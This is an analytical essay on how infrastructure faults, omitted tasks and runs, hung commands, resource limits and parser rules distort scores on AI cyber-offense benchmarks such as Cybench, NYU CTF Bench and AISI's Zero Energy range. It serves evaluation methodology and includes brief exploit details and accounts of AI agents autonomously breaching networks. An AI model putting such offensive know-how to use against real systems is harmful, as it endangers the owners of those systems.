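The main text of *CyberEvolver* gives the size of the benchmark as 200 tasks, but its scores fit 192, the number that *Cyber-Zero* kept. With the model Kimi K2.5 and 16 attempts at each task, its starting agent solved 39.6% of tasks, or 76 out of 192. After the agent had modified itself, it solved 54.7%, or 105 out of 192. Neither percentage matches a whole number of tasks out of 200.

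A two-point difference hardly matters next to the 15-point improvement the paper reports. The difference is even smaller for weaker agents. The best model trained in *Cyber-Zero* solved 13.5% of the 192 tasks, which would be 13.0% of 200.

Scores for a single category can change much more. Five of the eight tasks that *Cyber-Zero* dropped are in web exploitation, which originally had only 19. If those five are impossible, an agent that solves every working web task would score 74% in that category on the original benchmark, which a reader could easily mistake for a weakness in web hacking.

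The competition's organisers have since moved to a smaller set for AI agents. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) uses 50 tasks adapted from the benchmark and keeps the same file format. It should be easier to keep 50 tasks working than 200, but each broken task lowers the maximum score by 2 percentage points instead of half a point.

### Why competition tasks decay

Organisers have little reason to keep a puzzle running after the competition ends. *Cyber-Zero* describes access to the vulnerable servers as short-lived, with minimal maintenance or documentation afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried to identify the software that had hosted the 192 online competitions held from January to August 2025. They couldn't do so for 73 of them (38%), because the servers had become inaccessible or the organisers restricted access.

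A team that saves the server's code still has to make it run on newer machines. The build instructions for some older CSAW tasks require specific, outdated package versions. Shao and colleagues avoid rebuilding by publishing finished images, which already contain the installed software. But every evaluation then depends on Docker Hub, the website that stores the images, and on machines that can still run them. In the description of one task, Humm_sCh-t, its author warns that they could not get it to run on anything but Ubuntu 17.10. The agent's own container has Ubuntu 22.04, so an attack tested on a copy there may give a different result than it would on the real server.

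Missing files are the hardest problem to fix. Someone who understands a task can write a new Compose file for it, as Lee and colleagues did for several tasks, but they could not restore any of the five tasks that lacked essential files. Nobody can reconstruct a missing disk image or encrypted message from the task's description.

Age explains only some of the faults. Six of the ten tasks on *Cyber-Zero*'s list date from 2023, the newest year in the benchmark, although that year supplied just 41 of the 200 tasks. These tasks were at most about a year old when the benchmark came out in 2024. Somebody probably left out their configuration files when packaging them, so choosing recent competitions would not have prevented the problem. Recent tasks do have the advantage of fewer published solutions, which agents with web access sometimes copy.

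## Cybench, CVE-Bench and official reports: checked tasks, omitted tasks and unfinished runs

Cybench has a stronger safeguard against broken tasks than the connection tests behind NYU CTF Bench. Each of its 40 tasks comes with a solution script, which an automated system runs to confirm that the task can be built and solved. If a task or run still breaks on the evaluators' own machines, they can omit the task, omit the run or count the run as a failure. Their choice can reverse the models' ranking.

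### What a solution script proves

The original competitions provide some evidence that Cybench's tasks can be solved. The first human team to solve each one took between 2 minutes and 24 hours 54 minutes. But those teams attacked the organisers' servers, whereas the scripts that Zhang and colleagues added test the benchmark's own copy of the tasks. The scripts run under continuous integration, which repeats a project's tests automatically, typically whenever somebody changes the code.

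A short script can test MOTP, the website with the faulty login check, by carrying out the known attack and reading the flag in the reply. If that flag matches the stored one, the containers were built, the web server started, the installed version of PHP still makes the loose comparison that the attack needs, the flag was in place, and the answer key is right.

Regular checks of this kind would have caught many of the faults in the two older benchmarks. A script for an InterCode-CTF task would have stopped working when picoCTF switched off the server. The NYU tasks without a Compose file would have failed at once, and so would InterCode-CTF's task 15, because its stored flag had the wrong format.

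### What the script doesn't test

A solution script already contains what the agent has to discover. If google2fa.php, the file with the faulty comparison, were missing from the agent's container, the MOTP script would still pass because it never opens that file, but the agent would have to guess the weakness. A script also doesn't use the prompt, so running it wouldn't reveal a wrong file name like the one in InterCode-CTF's challenge 79.

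The script may also have access that the agent lacks. Inspect Evals has its own version of Cybench, which can run in two kinds of sandbox. The Docker sandbox has unrestricted network access, while the Kubernetes one lets the evaluator choose which internet domains the agent can reach. If a script downloads a package while it runs, its success in the Docker sandbox doesn't show that the task works in the Kubernetes one.

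Another limit is that a task can break without any change to its code, for example when a download disappears, and a system that runs only after code changes won't detect this. Inspect Evals partly addresses the problem. Many of its challenges come with a "solution" variant, and one command runs all of these to verify that the challenges are solvable. An evaluator can run it on the same machines and on the same day as the real test. But the documentation refers to the solution variant "for each challenge (that has one)", so a run with no failures may not cover the whole set. Comparing the list of verified challenges with the list the agent will attempt would show any gaps.

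For some challenges, the same version downloads prebuilt containers from a public registry but copies the agent's files from the source code. If a maintainer updated only one of these, they could stop matching. The solution script would still pass as long as its attack worked on the downloaded server, even if the agent's files described a different program. There is no sign that this has happened in Cybench.

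One success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a target fails to start one time in ten, a single check will still pass 90% of the time. An evaluator would need 29 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Few evaluators would do that for 40 tasks, but running each script five or ten times would at least expose the worst cases, such as the eight NYU tasks that *CyberEvolver* excluded because they started unreliably.

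### Working tasks, failing scaffolds

The solution script also bypasses the scaffold, and a scaffold can make an agent fail a working task. Robust CBC, a Cybench task, has a menu-driven service at the address robust:1337. Zhang and colleagues report that their standard agent, which sends separate commands, never connected to it. They also tried a pseudoterminal, which keeps a session open so that the agent can type into a running program. With that scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started a scan for open ports, noticed that it was too slow and interrupted it with Ctrl+C. The solution script makes it unlikely that a dead server caused the first agent's failure, but it doesn't show whether the scaffold or the model did.

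The pseudoterminal also caused problems, because it runs a command only if the model ends it with a newline, the equivalent of pressing Enter. In one attempt at a task called Urgent, GPT-4o left out the newline and received a message that no output had arrived for 30 seconds. It concluded that the terminal or the environment had a significant problem. It added the newline only after eight more rounds, then omitted it again. In another attempt at the same task, it ended every command correctly.

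Nothing had broken, so the agent's diagnosis was wrong. An auditor searching logs for complaints about the environment could easily miscount this run as an infrastructure failure. The prompt explained the format and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it consistently, so the mistake was GPT-4o's, although it has little to do with hacking.

### Forty tasks, 39 or 38

*Cyber-Zero*'s audit gives some idea of whether the scripts help. It dropped 17 of the 300 tasks in InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench and repaired three others, but kept all 40 from Cybench. *Cyber-Zero* reports that 6% of tasks across the three benchmarks were problematic. The 20 tasks dropped or repaired outside Cybench are already 5.9% of the 340 total, so even allowing for rounding, it could have repaired at most two Cybench tasks.

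That is encouraging but not conclusive. The other two benchmarks had 17 unusable tasks in 300, and if Cybench had the same rate, an auditor would still find none among 40 about 10% of the time. Cybench is also newer than InterCode-CTF and draws on more recent competitions than most of NYU CTF Bench, so its tasks have had less time to break.

Even so, not everyone runs all 40 tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* uses the Inspect Evals version and says the full set has 39, while the Inspect Evals documentation lists 40. If the missing task no longer works, leaving it out is right, but readers still need to know which one it is. Cybench has only two binary exploitation tasks, for example, so losing one of them would halve that category.

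In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Pro seems to have attempted only 38 of the 39 challenges. The other models have 117 runs each, three per challenge, while DeepSeek v4 Pro has 114, enough for three runs at each of 38 challenges. The absence of all three runs for one challenge suggests a deliberate exclusion, a recurring fault or an older version of the set, rather than three random crashes.

The missing runs have a small effect on the results. DeepSeek v4 Pro succeeded in 50 of 114 runs, or 43.9%, which is equivalent to solving 16.7 challenges. The results table lists 17.1, which is 43.9% of 39. In effect, this treats the model as if it would have done as well on the missing challenge as on the others. It also lowers the model's cost per solved challenge from about $3.87 to the published $3.78. The same method would matter more if ten challenges were missing, especially if those were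 the hard ones.

The problem is likely to be worse for benchmarks built on real software. CVE-Bench, for example, tests attacks on real web applications instead of purpose-built puzzles. These applications often need a database and other services besides the web server, and each must work on the evaluator's machines. A solution script is more useful there because more can go wrong. The number of challenges a developer ran and its reasons for omitting any are therefore as important as the CVE-Bench score it reports.

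### Counting a stopped run as a failure

*Beyond Success Rate* treats stopped runs more strictly than missing ones. Each run has a spending cap, and the harness aborts any run that exceeds it and counts it as a failure. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of challenges with a cap of $2.10. When Kassianik and colleagues, who ran the tests, replayed the same logs with a cap of $0.80, only 76.1% counted as solved. The roughly ten-point difference comes from runs that needed more than $0.80 to succeed. This rule is fair because the paper is about what an agent can do for a given price.

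The harness also stops a run the first time it detects a refusal. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains no tool call and matches a list of apologetic or policy-related phrases, or if the provider reports that its content filter blocked the reply. Phrase matching could wrongly end the run of an agent that writes "I'm sorry, that exploit was wrong" and plans to try another in its next message. That would be a harness bug. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge that the text detector is a heuristic.

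Refused runs count as failures. The next table shows how this affects the results of the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The last column leaves out the refused runs.

| Model | Refused runs | Solved, of all 117 runs | Solved, of runs not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 93 (79.5%) | 93 of 107 (86.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 77 (65.8%) | 77 of 78 (98.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 11 (9.4%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |

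The order of the three models reverses depending on whether refusals count as failures. Sol comes last by a wide margin if they do, but it solved every challenge it didn't refuse.

The last column is also a poor measure of skill. Eleven runs is a small sample, and Sol may have refused mainly on certain kinds of challenge, perhaps the ones that looked most like real attacks. The method also labels a run as refused only if it failed, so every success stays in the last column. Still, 9.4% is a very poor estimate of Sol's hacking ability. In the most extreme case, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tool, and the paper attributes its score of 0% to a policy filter, not to a lack of ability.

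### The unfinished run in Zero Energy

AISI followed a different rule in December 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network rather than a single puzzle). The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with no login credentials and has to break into the research department of a fictional company. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), it succeeds if it recovers the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the department's main administrator account.

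The summary of the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that these two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range "in every completed run", while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The institute thus left that run out of the count instead of scoring it as a failure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the same numbers.

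It is easy to leave out the number of unfinished runs. The results paragraph of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) mentions "all 11 runs that finished" but not how many started. The opening of Zorz's article says only that the models succeeded in every completed run. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell whether one run was missing or ten.

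The omission is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the agent. That is harder to establish for a cyber range than for an ordinary puzzle, because an attacker can crash the machines it attacks. A server may fail because its host ran out of disk space, which is an infrastructure failure, or because the agent's faulty exploit corrupted the server's memory. In the second case, the crash is part of a failed attack, and leaving out the run would overstate the agent's ability. The host machine's logs and the agent's last commands would normally show which happened.

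Longer runs also have more time to encounter a fault. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven runs of 42.6 hours total about 470 hours. If faults occur about once in that time, a 42.6-hour run has roughly a 9% chance of encountering one and a 15.4-hour run about 3%. These figures are crude because they are based on a single fault, but they explain why the slower model might be the one to lose a run.

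A slow or stuck agent is therefore more likely to drop out of the results than one that succeeds quickly. If evaluators omit all interrupted runs, the success rate will tend to be slightly too high and the typical time too short. When patients leave a medical study early, researchers keep them in the analysis up to the point where they left. Evaluators could likewise report, for example, that the agent had not succeeded after 60 hours, when the machine failed. Sixty hours without success would be weak evidence against the model, and three hours would be almost none, because the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than five.

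Counting the run as a failure instead of leaving it out makes a modest difference for GPT-6 Astra. It lowers the success rate from 100% (11 of 11 runs) to 92% (11 of 12), and the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval from about 76% to about 66%. Both success rates are surprisingly high for a network that AISI had expected to remain difficult for some time.

The difference matters even less for the safety rating that the result informs. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Thesis9 reports that AISI's results support this rating, in particular the criterion that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. One valid success is enough to show that a model can do this, and GPT-6 Astra had 11.

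A replacement run would have removed the doubt. At the median, it would have taken less than two days and cost $429, whereas the range took five months to build.

### A test without a reference solution

Zero Energy has no planted attack route and no reference solution, and both affect the interpretation of its results more than the missing run does. Earlier AISI ranges contained a route planted for the agent to find. Leaving one out made Zero Energy more realistic, but it also meant that the designers couldn't write a solution script for an intended attack, so nobody could be sure that the network could be broken into until an agent succeeded. If only GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the test, its failures would have been impossible to interpret. The Astra models' successes showed that a break-in was possible.

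But those successes happened in a faulty setup. Zorz quotes AISI's technical report on a misconfigured router in the range that let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The agent could then reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The runs therefore show only that the range can be solved with that head start, and a future agent that fails from the starting position AISI intended may be facing a harder problem than the Astra models did.

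AISI also had to disable a Windows feature that isolates passwords and other secrets from the rest of the system and includes a component called Credential Guard. According to Zorz, the feature didn't work well with the nested virtual machines in the range. Unlike omitting a broken task, which removes an impossible demand on the agent, leaving out a defence probably makes the test easier. This one could well have mattered, since the goal was to recover a password hash.

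Sol's zero is still informative. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so refusals are a much less likely explanation for it than for Sol's 9.4% on Cybench. The score is also zero whether or not interrupted runs are counted. Thesis9 adds that, according to AISI, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so failing within this particular budget doesn't show that Sol is unable to do the task.

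### Choosing what to count

Which of the three rules is best depends on what stopped the agent and what the score is meant to measure.

| Rule | Example | When it is reasonable | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the task | *Cyber-Zero* drops 17 tasks from two benchmarks | No agent could solve the task in this setup | Evaluators drop different tasks but publish percentages that look comparable |
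| Omit the run | AISI leaves out one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs | The cause had nothing to do with the agent | Slow attempts encounter more faults and drop out more often |
| Count the run as failed | *Beyond Success Rate* does this with refusals and runs over the spending cap | The claim is about what a model delivers at that price, with its safeguards on | The score looks like a measure of skill |

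Omitting the task is the riskiest of the three if the evaluator hasn't checked that it is broken. A hard task with an elaborate setup is more likely to cause problems on new machines than a simple one with a single text file, so dropping every task that won't start can unintentionally make a benchmark easier. If the task's solution script passes, that is a strong reason to keep the task and look for the fault in the evaluator's own setup.

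Counting infrastructure failures as failed runs prevents the evaluator from excusing bad results by blaming the infrastructure. But it can understate a model's abilities, which is the worse error in a test for dangerous ones. Omitting those runs avoids this problem, as long as the evaluator reports how many runs started, how many finished and what stopped the rest.

Setting the rule for excluding runs before anyone has seen the results also helps. Evaluators usually look for faults only in failed runs, since a success gives them no reason to investigate. If ten runs hit the same brief network outage and five still succeed, the evaluator might drop the five failures and report five successes out of five. To avoid this, the evaluator has to apply the same test to every log, including logs from successful runs.

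## Hung commands, timeouts and memory limits

GPT-6 Astra lost one of its 12 runs in Zero Energy to an infrastructure fault. Hung programs ended a much larger share of runs in the experiments that Lee and colleagues did for CTFusion. When they sorted the logs of 3,024 runs on NYU CTF Bench by how each run ended, they found that 870 (29%) ended because a program never returned control to the agent. The runs used two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, each with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

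| How the run ended | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 90 | 68 | 158 |
| Reached the $3 cost limit | 793 | 503 | 1,296 |
| Agent gave up | 281 | 419 | 700 |
| Suspended | 291 | 579 | 870 |
| All runs | 1,455 | 1,569 | 3,024 |

The counts for each agent are calculated from percentages in the paper. The cost limit was deliberate, so the runs that reached it are ordinary failures for that budget. The suspended runs are harder to interpret because the agent had money left but never got another turn.

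### How one command can end a run

Many scaffolds run one command at a time and wait for it to finish. Until then, the model receives nothing and can't act, even to interrupt the command with Ctrl+C.

The editor vi can hang a run, and so can a program that displays a prompt and waits for an answer. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a comparison of hacking agents, describes how such a prompt stopped an agent called VulnBot. VulnBot couldn't install phpggc, a program that builds attack strings for PHP websites, but it issued its prepared phpggc command anyway. The system couldn't find the program and displayed a prompt offering to install it, "(N/y)". Nobody answered, and the run hung.

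Agents also write scripts that wait for output that never arrives. Lee and colleagues often saw this in binary exploitation, where a script expects a certain output from the target program. In target_practice, a task that D-CIPHER solved, the target prompts for input, treats it as an address and runs the code stored there. The agent's script connected, waited for the prompt, sent 0x400717 (the address of a function that prints the flag) and received the flag. If the script had expected a prompt that differed by one letter, the script and the target would have waited for each other forever.

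In cryptography tasks, the command that hangs is typically a script that searches for a key with no upper bound. In forensics tasks, it is typically a scan of a disk image or memory dump of several gigabytes. These programs are still working, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a search will finish in a minute or never.

In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often commands hang when nobody responds to them. They studied ordinary command-line work, not hacking, and collected 158 commands that prompt the user or open an editor or a similar program. They could run 125 of these at a terminal with nobody typing, and 123 hung.

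A hung command also keeps the usual limits from ending a run. Lee and colleagues list three reasons for their system to stop: a correct flag, $3 of spending, or the agent's own decision to quit. A model waiting for output generates no text and costs nothing, so none of the three can apply. Something must have ended the suspended runs, possibly the allocated time that the paper mentions. The paper also prints a log in which each command's result has a "timed_out" field, so D-CIPHER's scaffold probably had a time limit on single commands. Lee and colleagues don't explain why this limit failed to return control to the agent.

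The hangs may not be typical of D-CIPHER. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested the agent on the same benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four models that Lee and colleagues didn't use. Its list of reasons for ending a run doesn't include hangs. Hangs may have been rare in those tests, or hung runs may have been counted under "Error". Lee and colleagues also changed the interfaces of both agents to connect them to CTFusion, which could have introduced a harness bug.

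### The success rate with and without the hung runs

The agents solved the task in 158 of 3,024 runs, or 5.2%. Without the suspended runs, the rate is 158 of 2,154, or 7.3%.

The comparison between the two agents changes more, with EnIGMA's lead shrinking from 1.9 percentage points to 0.9. EnIGMA's rate rises from 6.2% to 7.7%, while D-CIPHER's rises further, from 4.3% to 6.9%, because it lost 37% of its runs to hangs and EnIGMA lost only 20%. If the runs were independent, the first gap would be a little over two standard errors and the second less than one, so the remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

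Leaving out the hung runs amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the others, so 7.7% and 6.9% can't be taken as the agents' true abilities. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

| If the suspended runs had finished, they would have succeeded | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| Never (the rate over all runs) | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Half as often as the other runs | 7.0% | 5.6% |
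| As often as the other runs | 7.7% | 6.9% |
| Always | 26.2% | 41.2% |

The last row is absurd, but it shows that the counts alone can't even settle which agent is better.

The hung runs would probably have done worse than average anyway. Lee and colleagues associate the stalls with binary exploitation, cryptography and forensics, the three categories with the lowest success rates. Runs that go badly also issue more commands than runs that succeed early, so they have more chances to hang. And an agent that starts a hopeless brute-force search has often failed already. But an agent has to get fairly far before it can run an exploit script against a target, so some of the hung runs may have been closer to the flag than runs in which the agent gave up.

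All of these rates per run are also lower than they would be with a fixed number of attempts. The agents solved 156 combinations of task and model in 158 successful runs, so the evaluators almost always stopped after the first success. A task that an agent would have solved three times out of three therefore adds only one success, while a task it can't solve adds three failures.

The paper's main results use pass@3, on which EnIGMA scores 16.3% and D-CIPHER scores 12.6%. If hangs occurred at random, even D-CIPHER's 37% hang rate would spoil all three runs for only about 5% of tasks. But an agent can hang on every attempt if the task leads it to write the same kind of script each time.

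### Who is to blame for a hang

The main argument for counting a hang against the agent is that the agent chose the command. People who work at a terminal soon learn how to exit vi and that a script talking to a network service needs a timeout. Pwntools, a Python library common in such scripts, has a setting for this. An attacker on a real network would run into the same programs, and no evaluator would step in when one hung. Excusing every hang would therefore give agents credit for precautions they didn't take.

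A person who opens vi by accident loses only a few seconds, because they can see what happened and press a key. The agent can't see the screen and doesn't get a turn in which to respond. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* attributes hangs like VulnBot's to software that monitors a program's output but can't detect that the program is waiting for input.

The CTFusion logs partly support this view. Both agents used the same models on the same tasks, but D-CIPHER's runs hung almost twice as often. The difference must therefore come largely from the software around the model. Udeshi and colleagues note that D-CIPHER lacks EnIGMA's interactive tools, which let the model use a debugger or talk to a server over several turns without blocking the scaffold. This is a plausible explanation, but EnIGMA still had 291 hangs, and a debugger tool doesn't prevent hangs caused by endless loops.

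Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by writing tasks in which a program requests input before it does what the task requires, such as a script that needs confirmation during a database migration. They ran mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, on these tasks with five models. It succeeded in 158 of 225 runs with a plain terminal, where each unanswered request used up a 30-second limit. It succeeded in 176 when a tool called Receipt detected the wait, interrupted the program and showed the agent the request.

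In a further comparison, the tool interrupted the program in both conditions but explained why in only one. The explanation raised the number of successes from 161 to 174. Since the models and tasks were the same, the missing information must have caused some of the failures. It can't have caused all of them, because even with Receipt the agent failed in 49 of 225 runs.

A failure that an engineer can fix is not always the harness's fault. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), two researchers classified 200 failed runs by five hacking agents. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, got a command wrong or misread the output, and better tooling can fix such failures. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory that persist with good tools. When the researchers gave one agent, PentestGPT, documentation it had lacked, its success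 rate on 104 web tasks rose from 27% to 38%, even though nothing had been wrong with the harness or the tasks.

Whether to count hangs as failures depends on what the score is supposed to describe. D-CIPHER includes its scaffold, so somebody deciding whether to use D-CIPHER should count its hangs as failures. Somebody who wants to know how well GPT-4.1 can hack should exclude some or all of them. For that purpose, it seems fair to attribute the bad command to the model and its consequences to the scaffold. Opening vi should use up one turn and perhaps a minute, but in these runs it used up all the remaining budget.

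### Closed inputs and time limits

The easiest way to prevent hangs is to close the program's input, so that a program that asks a question immediately gets an end-of-file instead of waiting for an answer. This would probably have gotten VulnBot past its "(N/y)" prompt, since the capital N conventionally marks the default answer. When Yang and colleagues tested 156 commands with the input closed, only 14 still hung.

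But 18 of the 156 reported success without doing what the command asked. For example, a file deletion that normally asks for confirmation left the files in place. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally ask for. An agent that receives a success code has little reason to check the result, so it may continue as if the step had worked. The log also no longer contains an obvious hang for an auditor to find. Closed input is also a poor fit for hacking tasks where the agent has to type replies into a menu, such as Cybench's Robust CBC.

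Some scaffolds avoid blocking by typing the agent's commands into a terminal and returning after a delay the agent chooses. Terminus 2, the scaffold from the makers of the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, works this way. If a program prompts for input in the meantime, it reads the agent's next command as the answer. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a script read a queued "cd" command as its answer and rebuilt the database. Terminus 2 completed 17 of 25 such tasks without Receipt and all 25 with it.

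These choices can change how models rank. Llama-3.3-70B came seventh of eight with closed input and third with a plain terminal. That result comes from only 15 tasks, all designed so that an unanswered question would matter. Yang and colleagues also replayed waits from public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The wait recurred in 28 tasks, and no confirmation question blocked the required action in any of them. The effect on ordinary leaderboards is therefore probably much smaller.

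A time limit on each command is the more general solution, but scaffolds differ widely in how long they wait and what they do next. Yang and colleagues examined eight scaffolds. Among them, mini-SWE-agent kills a command after 30 seconds and OpenCode after 120, while Aider has no limit. Claude Code also waits 120 seconds, but then moves the command to the background and lets the agent continue.

The last approach suits hacking best. A full port scan or a password search can easily take more than 30 seconds, and an agent that loses every such command will look as if it can't scan a network or crack a password. Cutting off programs that go quiet causes the same problem. Yang and colleagues tried a watchdog that ended commands after one second of silence, and it stopped 82 of 119 commands that weren't waiting for input.

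Receipt does better because it uses operating system data on what each program is waiting for. It reports a program that has been waiting for input for a second, printing nothing and using almost no processor time. It recognised 85% of the waits in the test and raised no false alarms. For hacking, though, it would miss two of the main kinds of hang, which only a time limit catches. It would miss an endless loop because the loop keeps the processor busy. It would also miss a script that waits for the wrong prompt from a remote target, because it ignores programs that are waiting for a network connection, since another computer may still reply.

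### Memory limits and a 6-point gap

Memory limits can end a run just as abruptly. The best evidence on their effect comes from coding tasks, not hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The company had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

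The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. A container has two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a hard limit at which the system kills it, and Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure. Suppose that figure is 2 GB. A program that normally uses 1.5 GB may briefly need 2.1 GB to unpack a software package, and the system would then kill the container. With a hard limit of 6 GB, the container would survive the same peak. The service behind the public leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation for a short time.

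Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures (1x) to no limit. It kept the model, harness and tasks the same, and published error rates for three of the six settings.

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, no headroom | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
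| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The 5.3-point fall in crashes does not seem to account for the 6-point rise in success, because the two changes happened at different stages. Most of the crashes disappeared between 1x and 3x, where the success rate barely moved. Between 3x and no limit, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4.

Anthropic concludes that most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not on its way to a solution. If that is right, leaving out crashed runs makes a success rate too high, which is another reason to distrust the adjusted CTFusion figures. The averages don't prove it, however. Success rose by 6 points overall and by almost 4 above 3x, which leaves about 2 points for the step from 1x to 3x, where the crash rate fell by 3.7 points. The numbers would be the same if about half of the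 runs that no longer crashed had succeeded. Anthropic treats those 2 points as noise and bases its conclusion on what it saw in the runs themselves.

Above 3x, the extra memory not only prevented crashes but also made other approaches possible. In the bn-fit-modify task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models first install large data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less memory. The argument about hangs applies here too, because the limit kills the container but the agent chose the approach that exceeded it. A tight limit therefore favors models that happen to choose approaches that use less memory.

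Six points is a lot on a leaderboard where the top entries are often only a few points apart, but scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Anthropic's p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for its gap, but comparing just one run at each setting could not have ruled chance out.

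The size of the effect depends on the tasks. When Anthropic gave agents up to five times the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, scores rose by only 1.54 points. It saw the effect in several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

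The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since acted on this. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that version 2.1, released in May, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, including eight that had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Version 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits. It gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. The maintainers treat a change in resources as a new version of the benchmark that requires new runs, so scores from before and after are not comparable.

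### Hacking work that needs time and memory

A hacking benchmark would not necessarily show the same 6-point effect, because the effect on SWE-bench was only a quarter as large. The InterCode-CTF tasks that ask for a string hidden in a small file would hardly be affected. But some hacking techniques use at least as much memory and processor time as the coding tasks that Anthropic tested.

Fuzzing shows most clearly how the number of processor cores can change an agent's score. A fuzzer feeds a program random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash, and it usually runs one copy per core. Suppose finding a crash takes two hours of processor time on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. Within a one-hour limit, the same agent running the same command would then have a 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, chance of success on one core and a 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, chance on four.

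A processor limit can make a brute-force attack fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. A program that tests ten million keys a second needs about seven minutes to try all 2³² keys of a weak cipher. If the container gets only half a core, the search takes 14 minutes, and with a ten-minute limit it fails unless it reaches the right key before then. Exceeding a processor limit usually slows a container down instead of killing it, so the log shows only a timeout. Some attacks on ciphers also store large tables. A table with 2²⁸ entries of 16 bytes takes up 4.3 GB, and building it in a 2 GB container would end the same way as the package installation in bn-fit-modify.

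Large disk images can cause both memory failures and timeouts. A script that loads a whole 5 GB image into memory needs at least 5 GB, while one that reads it in small pieces needs very little memory but may take a long time. Lee and colleagues mention timeouts on such files. They ran all their experiments on one server with six processor cores and 62 GB of memory, and enforced comparable limits for all agents but don't say what those limits were. Some of the forensics failures could therefore be due to the container's resource limits, although the low success rates in that category can be explained without them.

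An agent that reads the image in pieces, or splits its table into parts, is better at working within limits, and a test may reasonably reward that. For a test of dangerous abilities, generous limits are safer, because a real attacker can rent a bigger machine for a few dollars an hour. To find suitable limits, an evaluator could do as Anthropic suggests and raise them until the crashes largely stop, then check that the scores have not changed by more than chance. If the scores keep rising, as they did above 3x, the evaluator has to decide how large a machine to assume the attacker has.

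## Unreadable answers and lost context

A run can also fail in the scaffold even when every container works. The scaffold may not recognise a command or a flag in the model's reply, or the output of earlier commands may fill the model's context window, which ends the run or pushes out something the agent needed. In either case, the log often shows only that the run reached its limit.

### A correct answer that the parser rejects

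Suppose a scaffold accepts only lines that begin with "Command:" or "Answer:", the two labels in Cybench's standard scaffold. Suppose also that the agent has written a script, solve.py, that unscrambles a file and prints the flag. But the model habitually puts labels in bold, which in Markdown, a common text format, means surrounding them with asterisks.

| Model's text | Parser's rule | Logged result |
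|---|---|---|
| `**Command:** python3 solve.py` | Line must begin with `Command:` | "No command found"; nothing runs |
| `**Answer:** flag{one_byte_key}` | Line must begin with `Answer:` | "No answer found"; nothing reaches the grader |

The scaffold sends a format reminder, the model writes the same line again, and after 15 rounds the harness records a failure. In the second row, the agent has already solved the task. A parser that ignored asterisks would have accepted both lines.

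The prompts in *Cyber-Zero* require exactly one command per reply, in a code block at the end. Such strict rules are useful because a looser parser might run a command that the model mentioned but rejected, or run a second command before the model has received the result of the first.

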